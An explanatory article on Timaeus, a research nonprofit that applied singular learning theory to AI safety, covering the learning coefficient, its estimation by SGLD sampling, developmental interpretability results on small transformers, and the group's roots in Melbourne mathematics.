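# Timaeus and developmental interpretability groups as employers of mathematicians

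## What Timaeus was and why its research needed mathematicians

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organization that used singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to work on AI safety. It launched in October 2023 and worked remotely. By January 2026, when it advertised for researchers, it had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. In June 2026 its researchers joined members of the Alignment Team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, to start a larger nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, confirmed the merger to donors in *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026).

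At its launch, Timaeus promised "full stack" research, from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments. Its research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne. The reason a safety group would want an algebraic geometer starts with how neural networks learn.

### Training, loss and alignment

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. If there are d weights, one setting of them all is a point w in d-dimensional space. The loss function L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w predicts the data. Training is the search for weights with low loss, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI alignment"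 in a narrow sense, to mean the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what a human wants. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes internally.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment needs a theory connecting training data, a network's internal computations and its behaviour on new inputs. Two networks can reach the same training loss through different internal computations and then behave differently on inputs unlike the training data, and tests on familiar inputs won't reveal the difference. The usual alignment methods, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers, change the data and so shape the internal computations only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also address the objection that machine learning has come a long way by trial and error with almost no theory. They answer that engineers built steam engines by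 tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed pressures and temperatures to the point where accidents killed people. The parallel makes the demand for theory reasonable, but whether singular learning theory (SLT) is the right theory depends on how well it fits neural networks.

### Why neural networks are singular

Much of classical statistics applies only to regular models. A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, so the second condition means that a small change in any direction has some effect. A model that fails either condition is singular.

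Neural networks fail both conditions. A common building block, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU's input and halving its output leaves the function the network computes unchanged. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) introduces the subject with this example. Each ReLU therefore adds a direction in which the weights can move without changing the function. Murfet, Wei and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that for ordinary feedforward ReLU networks, the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

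The best-fitting weights don't always form a smooth curve or surface, which makes flat directions harder to deal with. For example, a network with one input x, two weights and output w₂w₁x, trained on data where the right output is always zero, fits perfectly whenever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0. These settings form two lines that cross at the origin, where the set has no single tangent direction. Geometers call such a point a singularity.

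Many standard formulas fail here because they use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the loss near its minimum with a quadratic function. The approximation requires the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives. The second derivative is zero along a flat direction, so the determinant is also zero and its logarithm is undefined.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe, the founder of SLT, replaced the curvature of the bowl with an exponent. Take a best-fitting setting w*, choose a small tolerance ε, and ask what volume V(ε) of nearby settings has a loss within ε of the minimum. Watanabe proved that as ε shrinks the volume follows the law

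V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the **learning coefficient** and m, a positive whole number, is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the law inside a small ball around one trained set of weights, and the λ they obtain there is the **local learning coefficient** (LLC). A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more settings fit almost equally well. Lau and colleagues also give it a meaning in terms of information. When m = 1, halving an already small error costs λ further bits of precision in the weights.

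We can calculate λ and m by hand for a few simple losses. With one weight w and loss w², the loss is below ε when |w| < √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. This is the regular case, and for a quadratic bowl in d weights, λ is d/2.

With loss w⁴ the condition becomes |w| < ε^(1/4), so the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. There is still one weight, but the valley floor is flatter, so the weight counts for half as much.

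The loss w₁²w₂² is, up to a constant, that of the two-weight network above. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| < √ε, which is a cross-shaped region around the two axes. In the quarter where both weights are positive, every value of w₂ qualifies when w₁ is below √ε, which gives an area of √ε. For larger w₁, w₂ must be below √ε/w₁, and integrating this bound over w₁ from √ε to 1 gives ½√ε(−log ε). Adding the two areas and multiplying by four for the four quarters gives V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε(−log ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

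| Loss | λ | m | Share of settings within ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The models in the last two rows both have two weights, but at this tolerance the singular one has about 700 times as many acceptable settings. Counting parameters doesn't capture this difference. When the loss is a quadratic bowl in d′ directions and flat in all the others, λ equals d′/2, so 2λ is the number of directions that affect the loss. For w⁴, 2λ is one half. Murfet and colleagues admit that a fractional count may be disconcerting, but argue that 2λ is the only geometrically meaningful count.

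### Where algebraic geometry enters

Integration by hand stops working for anything much larger, because the low-loss region becomes too complicated. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can always simplify a set of this kind, a result called resolution of singularities. In SLT the theorem supplies a map w = g(u) from a smooth space, covered by patches with their own coordinates u. Within each patch, the loss above its minimum becomes a single product, u₁^(2k₁) ··· u_d^(2k_d). The factor by which the map stretches volumes becomes u₁^(h₁) ··· u_d^(h_d), apart from a positive multiplier that doesn't affect the result. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it.

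The losses w², w⁴ and w₁²w₂² are already products, so every h is zero. The rule gives 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. For w₁²w₂² it gives 1/2 for each of the two coordinates, so m = 2. The bowl w₁² + w₂² is a sum, so it needs a change of coordinates. Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor in brackets is never zero, so it doesn't affect λ. The u₁² factor gives k = 1, and the map scales areas by |u₁|, which gives h = 1. Then λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the regular value d/2.

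Since the rule involves only whole numbers, λ is always rational. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but according to *Dead Directions* (2026), nobody can compute it in practice for a typical neural network. Lau and colleagues describe exact learning coefficients as unavailable except in a few cases, the most realistic being deep linear networks (networks whose layers only multiply by matrices). For other networks, researchers estimate λ numerically. Geoffrey Irving, who heads research at Resolution, the merged organization, gave resolution of singularities as one of two sources of its name.

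### Free energy and the price of complexity

So far λ is a fact about shapes. Its importance for learning comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner never settles on a single w. It spreads probability over all settings, giving each a weight of exp(−nL_n(w)) times a prior, where n is the number of data samples and L_n is the average loss on them. Add up the weight over a region, take minus the logarithm, and the result is the region's **free energy** F. Lower free energy means higher probability. For a region around w*,

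F ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n.

The second term can be derived roughly as follows. With n samples, a setting keeps a substantial weight only if its loss exceeds the minimum by at most about 1/n. When m = 1, the volume of such settings is V(1/n) ≈ c · n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. A multiplicity above 1 subtracts a much smaller term, (m−1) log log n. A region's penalty for poor fit grows in proportion to n, much faster than its penalty for complexity, which grows in proportion to log n.

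In a regular model the complexity penalty is (d/2) log n, the same as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for choosing between models. BIC would almost never accept a neural network, because d is so large. Murfet and colleagues call this a mathematical error, because BIC depends on the Laplace approximation. In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao proves that BIC's penalty is too large by (d/2 − λ) log n for certain linear models. With 100 parameters, λ = 2 and 10,000 samples, the excess would be about 442, equivalent to a difference of 0.044 in the loss on every sample.

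λ also governs prediction. The Bayesian learner's average error on new data falls as λ/n, so a network with millions of weights can still generalize well if its λ is small. Hoogland gave this as the attraction of the theory in AXRP's *38.2* (2024), an episode of an AI safety podcast: SLT offers an answer to why neural networks generalize as well as they do.

Suppose region A is simple and region B is complex, with a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 20. B has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 20 log n, which happens at about 19,800 samples. At 10,000 samples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 100 relative to A's, but its complexity raises it by 184, so nearly all the probability is on A. At 50,000, the figures are 500 and 216, so nearly all of it is on B. The changeover is abrupt. The odds are more than 150 to 1 for A at 19,200 samples and more than 150 to 1 for B at 20,350.

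Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same reasoning to alignment. Let B be the behaviour the developers intended, with all its exceptions and fine distinctions, and let A be a crude shortcut that handles most of the training examples. Even when B alone fits the data best, a learner with too few samples will prefer A.

"Simple" here means only having a low λ, as Lau and colleagues explain in reply to a criticism of SLT by the researcher Joar Skalse. Their example is a model with one weight and output w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, the loss nearby is quadratic, and λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it computes f₂, the loss nearby grows as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. The random table therefore counts as simpler than the identity in this model, so a preference for low λ can't by itself explain why real networks tend towards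 functions that a person would call simple. Lau and colleagues find the example contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two functions, but they leave the question open.

### Developmental interpretability

The free energy formula has another limitation, which mattered more to Timaeus. It describes a Bayesian learner as samples accumulate, whereas engineers train networks by SGD. Timaeus started from a bet that the abrupt changeovers also happen in SGD training.

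*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), published three months before Timaeus launched, introduced **developmental interpretability**, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training, mainly using measurements from SLT. Its working hypothesis was that much of this structure forms in phase transitions, periods of abrupt change that researchers can detect by measuring a quantity such as λ. The name follows developmental biology, which explains an organism by tracing its growth from the embryo. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the more established approach, usually take a fully trained network and look for its component features and circuits.

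The hope for alignment was that developers could catch a dangerous capability as it formed, then intervene or stop training. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that this understated the idea's value. He argued that between transitions a network changes slowly enough for an observer to see where it is heading, so extrapolation fails at the transitions. Hoogland and colleagues listed several ways the agenda could fail. Most structure might form gradually, or so many transitions might occur in quick succession that nobody could sort them. Each transition might involve nearly the whole network, or the structures might be too isolated from one another to explain the final model together.

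A reader of the launch announcement raised a more basic doubt about whether the plateau and drop often seen in loss curves is a phase transition in any strict sense. Murfet replied by distinguishing two kinds of transition. A Bayesian phase transition is a changeover like the one from A to B at 19,800 samples. A dynamical transition happens within one SGD run, when the weights stay for a while near one critical point of the loss (a point where the slope is zero) and then come under the influence of another. On Murfet's account, the same critical points govern both. If a run moves to a point with lower loss and higher λ, then by the arithmetic above there should be some sample size at which a Bayesian learner makes the same move. Researchers can check this by estimating λ at both points.

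Murfet said in October 2023 that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy networks, though he was reasonably confident that they exist. By February 2025 Timaeus had reported that small language models learn in stages, and that the LLC can be used to find the boundaries between stages even where they aren't visible in the loss curve. This is decent evidence for the hypothesis in small models, but nobody has proved the link between SGD and Bayesian learning. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who reviewed the 2023 post, said SLT lacked both that link and an account of what distinguishes neural network architectures from singular models in general. Kosoy also doubted that phase transitions should be the central focus, and would have focused on generalization instead.

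Timaeus did widen its agenda, and in October 2025 it restated developmental interpretability as a method of modeling SGD as an idealized Bayesian process, using SLT to make predictions and design measurements for that process, and then applying both to real training runs. Development remained central, but Hoogland explained that the early focus on it had been partly practical. Tracking the LLC through training gives a curve rather than the single number obtained from a finished network, so coarse tools yielded more information that way. As the tools became more precise, they became useful on finished networks too.

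### The training this calls on

AI researchers had largely overlooked SLT. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of introductory posts from 2023, suggests this was probably because the theory rests on highly technical algebraic geometry. A group that wanted to build on SLT therefore had reason to look for people who already had the background. Murfet and colleagues list that background as Bayesian statistics, empirical processes and algebraic geometry. The theory of empirical processes describes how averages over random samples fluctuate across a whole family of functions at once, and the free energy formula needs it because L_n depends on random data.

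The geometry is useful even where nobody can carry out a resolution. Geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, and they know which changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of the weights preserves the LLC. The ReLU rescaling described earlier is such a change. It can alter the curvature of the loss arbitrarily without changing the function, which has undermined earlier complexity measures based on curvature.

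The research draws on statistical physics because the Bayesian weighting exp(−nL_n(w)) has the form of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system at a fixed temperature. Here nL_n corresponds to energy and λ to heat capacity, so a slight rise in temperature raises the average energy by λ times that rise. The regular case is the equipartition theorem taught to physics students, in which each quadratic term in the energy contributes one half to λ. A quartic term such as w⁴ contributes a quarter. Timaeus also took its later tools from statistical physics and called them spectroscopy, after the practice of inferring a material's microscopic structure from the spectrum it emits.

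## How the organization grew out of mathematics at the University of Melbourne

Daniel Murfet learned the geometry behind SLT long before the statistics. In episode 31 of AXRP (2024), he recalled spending decades on derived categories, an abstract part of algebraic geometry, and on the mathematics of string theory, followed by several years on linear logic. He learned statistics and the theory of empirical processes later, as his interest shifted to neural networks.

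### Geometry, logic and Watanabe's book

Murfet's work in geometry already involved singularities. His University of Melbourne staff page, *Dr Daniel MURFET*, lists a 2018 paper on matrix factorisations. A matrix factorisation of a polynomial f is a pair of square matrices, with polynomials as entries, whose product in either order is f times the identity matrix. For example, x² + y² can't be factored into real polynomials of lower degree, but the matrix with rows (x, y) and (−y, x), times the matrix with rows (x, −y) and (y, x), equals x² + y² times the identity. Near a point where the set f = 0 is smooth, only trivial factorisations exist, so the nontrivial ones carry information about the set's singularities.

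Linear logic is a formal logic that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. Logicians can read a proof as a computer program, through what is called the Curry–Howard correspondence. Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, lists two preprints from 2018 in which he and James Clift encoded Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in linear logic and studied their derivatives. A derivative measures how a small change to a program would affect its output, which methods like SGD need to know. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2020), which they wrote with James Wallbridge, turned the search for a program into a learning problem with its own singularities. Two programs that compute the same function by different methods correspond to different minima of the loss, and λ can differ between those minima.

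This line of work carried over into Timaeus. In their 2023 agenda, Hoogland and colleagues used the Curry–Howard correspondence as a guide because, in one model of computation, it identifies a program with the record of how fixed rules built it from basic parts. They hoped to read the sequence of phase transitions in training as a similar record for a neural network. In February 2024, Timaeus named the geometry of program synthesis as one of two ambitious multi-year research programs, as a way to study which solutions a learner tends toward.

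Murfet had started following deep learning between about 2012 and 2014, through friends and colleagues at UCLA, where he was a postdoc. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and an early paper on scaling laws by Hestness and colleagues later persuaded him that deep learning had real scientific content. Scaling laws describe how a network's error falls in a regular way as its size and training data grow. He looked for a way to study these systems with the mathematics he had, and opened Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, but put it away because he thought geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics. When he came back to it, the people working on its theory were mostly Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, nearly all in Japan. Few mathematicians in Melbourne took deep learning seriously at that point.

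In October 2020 Murfet and others in the Melbourne Deep Learning Group released the paper arguing that deep learning is singular. Some of his master's students also turned to neural networks. The theses on his website up to 2020 cover subjects such as vertex algebras, Turing machines and quantum field theory. In October 2021 Liam Carroll wrote his thesis, *Phase transitions in neural networks*. His research page, *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, describes it as a study of how Watanabe's theory might explain generalization and phase transitions, worked out for small networks. Phase transitions became the working hypothesis of developmental interpretability less than two years later. Spencer Wong wrote on the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks in May 2022, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts on degeneracy in neural networks that October.

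### Metauni and the question of alignment

Murfet also taught outside the university, on metauni, an online learning community he had founded. Its members met in virtual spaces built on the game platform Roblox and the chat service Discord. In June 2022 he helped teach an introductory algebraic geometry class there. A seminar on SLT ran during 2022 and 2023, and the page for a later lecture course, *singular learning theory 2026* (2026), still lists the recordings next to Watanabe's two textbooks. An event notice on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, advertised two weekly metauni groups, one on SLT run by Murfet and one on AI safety run by Farrugia-Roberts.

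Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later one of the founders of Timaeus, wrote to Murfet to ask how SLT could contribute to alignment. Murfet missed the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he didn't think SLT was useful for alignment. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician, such as Vanessa Kosoy's, seemed far from statistical learning theory. SLT was also highly theoretical, and its link to SGD was unproven.

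He gave AXRP two reasons for changing his mind. He had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the problem of controlling intelligent machines, and thought it serious but not pressing because AI didn't work. He later came to believe that AI would work, but didn't connect the two beliefs until Gietelink Oldenziel's question.

Murfet's other reason was that the prospect of machines doing mathematics weakened his motive for doing it himself. He saw a theorem as a small addition to a collective human effort, worth making if it might otherwise have come decades later. Bringing a result forward by some years was worth much less if machines would soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents. He found it hard to continue his earlier research, and alignment gave him another use for his training. He credited Farrugia-Roberts as the person around him who cared most about alignment and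 the one he discussed it with most.

The metauni seminars led to a plan called "SLT for Alignment", in which Murfet sketched connections between SLT and mechanistic interpretability. In their later funding request on Manifund, a website where donors pay for projects directly, the founders called this plan the first proposal of developmental interpretability.

Jesse Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel had meanwhile introduced the theory to alignment researchers on LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish. The *Singular Learning Theory* page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, lists six posts, including an interview with Murfet and "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick". GreaterWrong dates another of the six, Hoogland's "Gradient surfing", to 6 February 2023. The page's main reading list comes from the metauni seminar, so the Melbourne teaching reached LessWrong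 fairly directly.

### From the summit to the launch

The next step was a two-week summit on SLT and alignment, which began on 19 June 2023. Its announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, described the first week as an introduction for anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. The lectures covered thermodynamics, catastrophe theory, algebraic geometry and SLT. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) invited people to watch these tutorials live from the Topos Institute. The speakers included Lin, one of the few people outside Japan who had written a doctoral thesis on SLT, Murfet, and Susan Wei, a statistician at the University of Melbourne. Watanabe gave the keynote address.

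In the second week, participants met in Berkeley to study the geometry behind a "toy model of superposition", a small network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. About 140 people took part online and 40 in person. The organizers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures. Carroll published the fourth part of *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, on phase transitions, during the event.

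Planning for Timaeus began that same month. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published the developmental interpretability agenda on 12 July, to mark the end of the summit. The same four made up the core team in the Manifund request, where they asked for money to carry out the agenda's first phase, a six-month test of whether the idea was viable.

The plan for the six months started with two systems in which researchers had already reported abrupt changes. The team would finish its analysis of the toy model of superposition, then do the same for induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. After that it would turn to a range of networks with known circuits and follow the same steps for each:

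1. Look for phase transitions using the loss, the learning coefficient and other measurements.
2. Sort the weights at each transition into state and control variables. In catastrophe theory, control variables change gradually and state variables can jump in response.
3. Work out which circuits form at the transition, and compare them with the circuits in the finished network.

The team also promised a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up AI capabilities, and measured its output in papers submitted to conferences or journals. Six months was short for a program of this size, but the summit had already produced preliminary results on the toy model.

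Timaeus announced its launch on 22 October 2023, with a first grant raised through Manifund. It could already list papers led by two Melbourne doctoral students, Edmund Lau and Zhongtian Chen. In February 2024, Timaeus noted that the first two papers in its list of results had been mostly or entirely finished before the launch. A research group that existed before Timaeus therefore contributed a good deal to its early scientific record.

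### Murfet's position at the launch

The launch announcement has two versions, which differ on whether Murfet belonged to the organization. The EA Forum version lists him first among the four core team members, as Research Director. The LessWrong version lists only three core team members and, below their names, credits Timaeus's research agenda to Murfet, "a mathematician at the University of Melbourne".

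The EA Forum version also names five doctoral students at Melbourne among the collaborators and describes a planned course at the university. The LessWrong version omits both, though it still includes Wei. The LessWrong text is probably later, since it places another collaborator, Jake Mendel, at the research organization Apollo Research, whereas the EA Forum text calls him independent. Someone seems to have revised the text to distinguish Timaeus more clearly from the university, though neither version gives a reason.

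In February 2024, Timaeus counted six people, three of them in the core team, and described Murfet's research group as a close collaborator. A year later, Timaeus wrote that it had started as "a team of four". That could mean either the four core members listed on the EA Forum or the three core members and one research assistant listed on LessWrong. *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Hoogland and Murfet, introduces both as founders.

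In practice Murfet helped build the organization. When a reader of the launch post asked what help the group needed, he answered that he had plenty of experience supervising master's and doctoral students and running an academic group, but that "scientific institution building is a next-level problem". He wanted advice on running distributed research groups and on balancing fundamental research with product development. He was also consulting people at the University of Melbourne, but Timaeus wasn't purely academic and their experience covered only some of its problems.

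### What the university supplied

The five doctoral students named at the launch were Lau, Chen, Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani, who was also enrolled in Paris. Hitchcock and Troiani had worked in Murfet's older research areas. Hitchcock's master's thesis was on Landau–Ginzburg models, a physical setting for matrix factorisations, and Troiani had written with Murfet on proofs in linear logic. Timaeus could therefore draw on people with years of relevant mathematical training without having to hire them first.

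The author lists of three early papers give some idea of how much of the work came from Melbourne. The first list below is from the LessWrong post *My hopes for alignment*, the second is from Murfet's posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, and the third is from ML Anthology's *Murfet, Daniel*. The affiliations are those Timaeus gave in October 2023.

| Paper | Authors at Melbourne | Murfet's former master's students | Other authors |
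|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) | Chen, Lau, Wei, Murfet | none | Mendel |
| *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) | Wei, Murfet | Farrugia-Roberts, Carroll | Hoogland, George Wang |
| *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025) | Murfet | none | Wang, Hoogland, van Wingerden, Zach Furman |

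The 2023 paper had five authors. Four were at the university, and of those only Murfet also appeared in any version of the Timaeus core team. The 2024 paper had six authors, four of whom were at Melbourne or had studied there under Murfet. On the third paper, Murfet was the only author from Melbourne, and the other four were Timaeus staff. Three papers are a small sample, but the change is what one would expect as Timaeus built its own research team.

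Some of the Melbourne researchers continued in this or related work after their degrees. Carroll is a researcher in Australia funded jointly by Timaeus and the Gradient Institute, according to Carroll's Alignment Forum profile. Lau had moved to UK AISI by November 2025 and played a leading role in its call for research in learning theory.

When it launched, Timaeus also aimed to pilot a course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at Melbourne in late 2024, modelled on the graduate courses in mathematical methods that physicists take. The course could have given mathematics students a regular route into the field. Timaeus did not mention it in its review of 2024, but that review was almost entirely about research, so the omission is only weak evidence that the course never ran.

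### Murfet's move to Timaeus

Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his mentor profile at MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers. The mathematician behind the agenda had therefore kept his university post for more than a year after the launch. This lowered the risk for both him and the small nonprofit, which had an established academic directing its work, but the arrangement depended heavily on one person.

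When Timaeus advertised remote jobs starting in April 2025, it expected to settle in Berkeley or London within six months. It listed Melbourne as a hub only later, by January 2026, so the hub probably had more to do with where Murfet and other staff lived than with any agreement with the university.

In November 2025, Murfet introduced a program on the mathematics of AI safety in Sydney and chaired a question session with Lau. The University of Sydney's *Seminars and other sessions from Mathematical Science of AI Safety* still listed his affiliation as the University of Melbourne. He may have kept an honorary position, or the organizers may have used an old affiliation, so the listing alone doesn't establish a formal tie.

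## The work a mathematician does in this research

Most of the tools that Timaeus built work by randomly sampling weights near those of a trained network and averaging some measurement over the samples. The local learning coefficient (LLC) was the first quantity that Timaeus and its collaborators in Melbourne estimated this way. Its definition involves a volume in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Nobody can compute such a volume directly, so getting from Watanabe's theorems to an experimental estimate takes several approximations.

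### From the free energy formula to an estimate

Rearranging the free energy formula gives λ ≈ (F − nL_n(w*)) / log n. The loss of the trained network, L_n(w*), is easy to measure, but computing F requires an integral over all the weights in a region. In 2013 Watanabe showed that a simpler quantity, the average of nL_n(w), matches F in its leading terms if each w is weighted by exp(−nβL_n(w)), with β = 1/log n. The factor β, which physicists call the inverse temperature, makes this distribution flatter than weighting by exp(−nL_n(w)) would.

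The samples must also stay close to w*. Lau and colleagues replaced the small ball in the definition of the LLC with a restoring pull of strength γ. Their sampler draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), and their estimate of the LLC is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)).

If random changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the estimate is low. The procedure runs as follows:

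1. Start from the trained weights w* and measure their loss.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss on a small batch of data, and move the weights a little way downhill.
3. Pull the weights back towards w*, more strongly the further they have moved.
4. Add random noise to every weight.
5. Record the loss, then repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds or thousands of times.
6. Discard the early samples, from before the loss levelled off. Average the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

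One round of steps 2 to 4 changes w by (ε/2)[−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus noise of variance ε, where L_m is the loss on a batch of m samples. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Without the pull toward w* and the noise, it would be ordinary SGD.

As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 data points, so log n is about 9.21 and nβ is about 1,086. If the trained network has a loss of 2.00 and the networks sampled near it average 2.05, the estimate is 1,086 × 0.05, or about 54.

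The formula gives the right answer in cases simple enough to work out by hand. With one weight, loss w² and no pull, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). Their average loss is also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct λ. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

For larger models, the best available test uses deep linear networks, because Miki Aoyagi has proved a formula for their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks with up to 100 million weights and estimated each network's LLC at a known best setting and at one found by SGD. Both sets of estimates agreed closely with Aoyagi's formula. No such formula exists for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

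### Where the estimate fails

Lau and colleagues found that the step size ε matters most. If it is too small, the samples don't spread far enough from w* and the estimate is too low, while if it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the calculation overflow. To choose ε, they calculate the acceptance probability used in an older sampling method that accepts or rejects each move, but they don't reject any moves. They adjust ε until the average probability is between 0.9 and 0.95.

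Running too few steps also gives a low estimate, and a loss that is still rising slowly is a warning sign. In the tests on linear networks, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of every run.

The estimate can be negative, although the true λ never is. This happens when the samples move into a region with lower loss than w*. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) described runs in which a badly chosen step size made the sampler drop from one critical point to one with lower loss, so the run measured the wrong part of the landscape. A smaller step size helped, but needed more steps.

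A strong pull prevents such escapes but distorts the estimate. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for Pythia, a family of open language models. With these settings, even a perfect sampler would count a direction with loss w² as 1/12 instead of 1/2, and a steeper direction with loss 100w² as 0.48. The pull therefore undercounts gently curved directions, which may partly explain why the Pythia estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. Urdshals and colleagues describe these estimates as unrealistic.

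They also report that the estimate changes with β, although in theory any value should give the same answer. The one value with a theoretical justification, 1/log n, was too small for stable sampling. Researchers therefore compare estimates made with identical settings, such as those for successive checkpoints (copies of one model's weights saved during training), and put much less trust in the absolute values.

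Sampling takes considerable computing power, but this hasn't stopped the work. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that sampling needs more memory than training, but that the usual methods of splitting a model across several chips make this manageable. The researchers had feared that larger models would need far more samples, but a few hundred samples from a handful of runs often gave consistent measurements.

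There is no proof that the sampler works. Theorems on SGLD guarantee convergence under conditions such as shrinking steps and very long runs, and some of their technical conditions don't hold for all neural networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes the same problem and shows that a finite number of transformations is enough to find the exact local learning coefficient of any polynomial in two variables. Without exact values, it is hard to tell whether a sampler has converged. A transformer has far more than two variables, though, and an algebraic geometer's training applies most directly to closing this gap.

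### Stages, heads and memorization in small transformers

The first large use of the estimator was to look for the changes that developmental interpretability had predicted. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve small regression problems from examples in its input.

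The researchers estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. This divided the language model's training into five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned common longer phrases. In the third stage it formed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and in the fourth it formed induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. In the fifth it converged.

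Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries using the LLC alone, then checked them against separate measurements of the model's behaviour and internal structure. Most stages matched a clear change in these measurements, and training from different random starting points gave similar divisions. For the regression model, they also tried standard measures of curvature, which didn't show the same clear boundaries. A weakness of the method is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. They used the estimator anyway and found it stable when the pull was strong enough.

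The LLC of a whole network can't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) addressed this in the same two-layer language model, which has 16 heads. They held all the weights outside one head fixed and sampled only the weights inside it. They could also replace the training text with another kind of data, such as computer code, to measure how much of the head's structure was used for that data.

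The heads' curves were similar at first, then spread apart. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head that Wang and colleagues had separately identified by what the heads do. In the second layer, heads with high values had memorized many common phrases, and heads with low values followed simple rules such as matching brackets. Two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it had specialized in patterns common in code. They then switched off each head in turn and looked at where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these places had more punctuation and special characters, as expected.

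The experiment only requires the estimates to rank the heads correctly by complexity. Wang and colleagues claim that the ranking is probably right, but not that the values are accurate.

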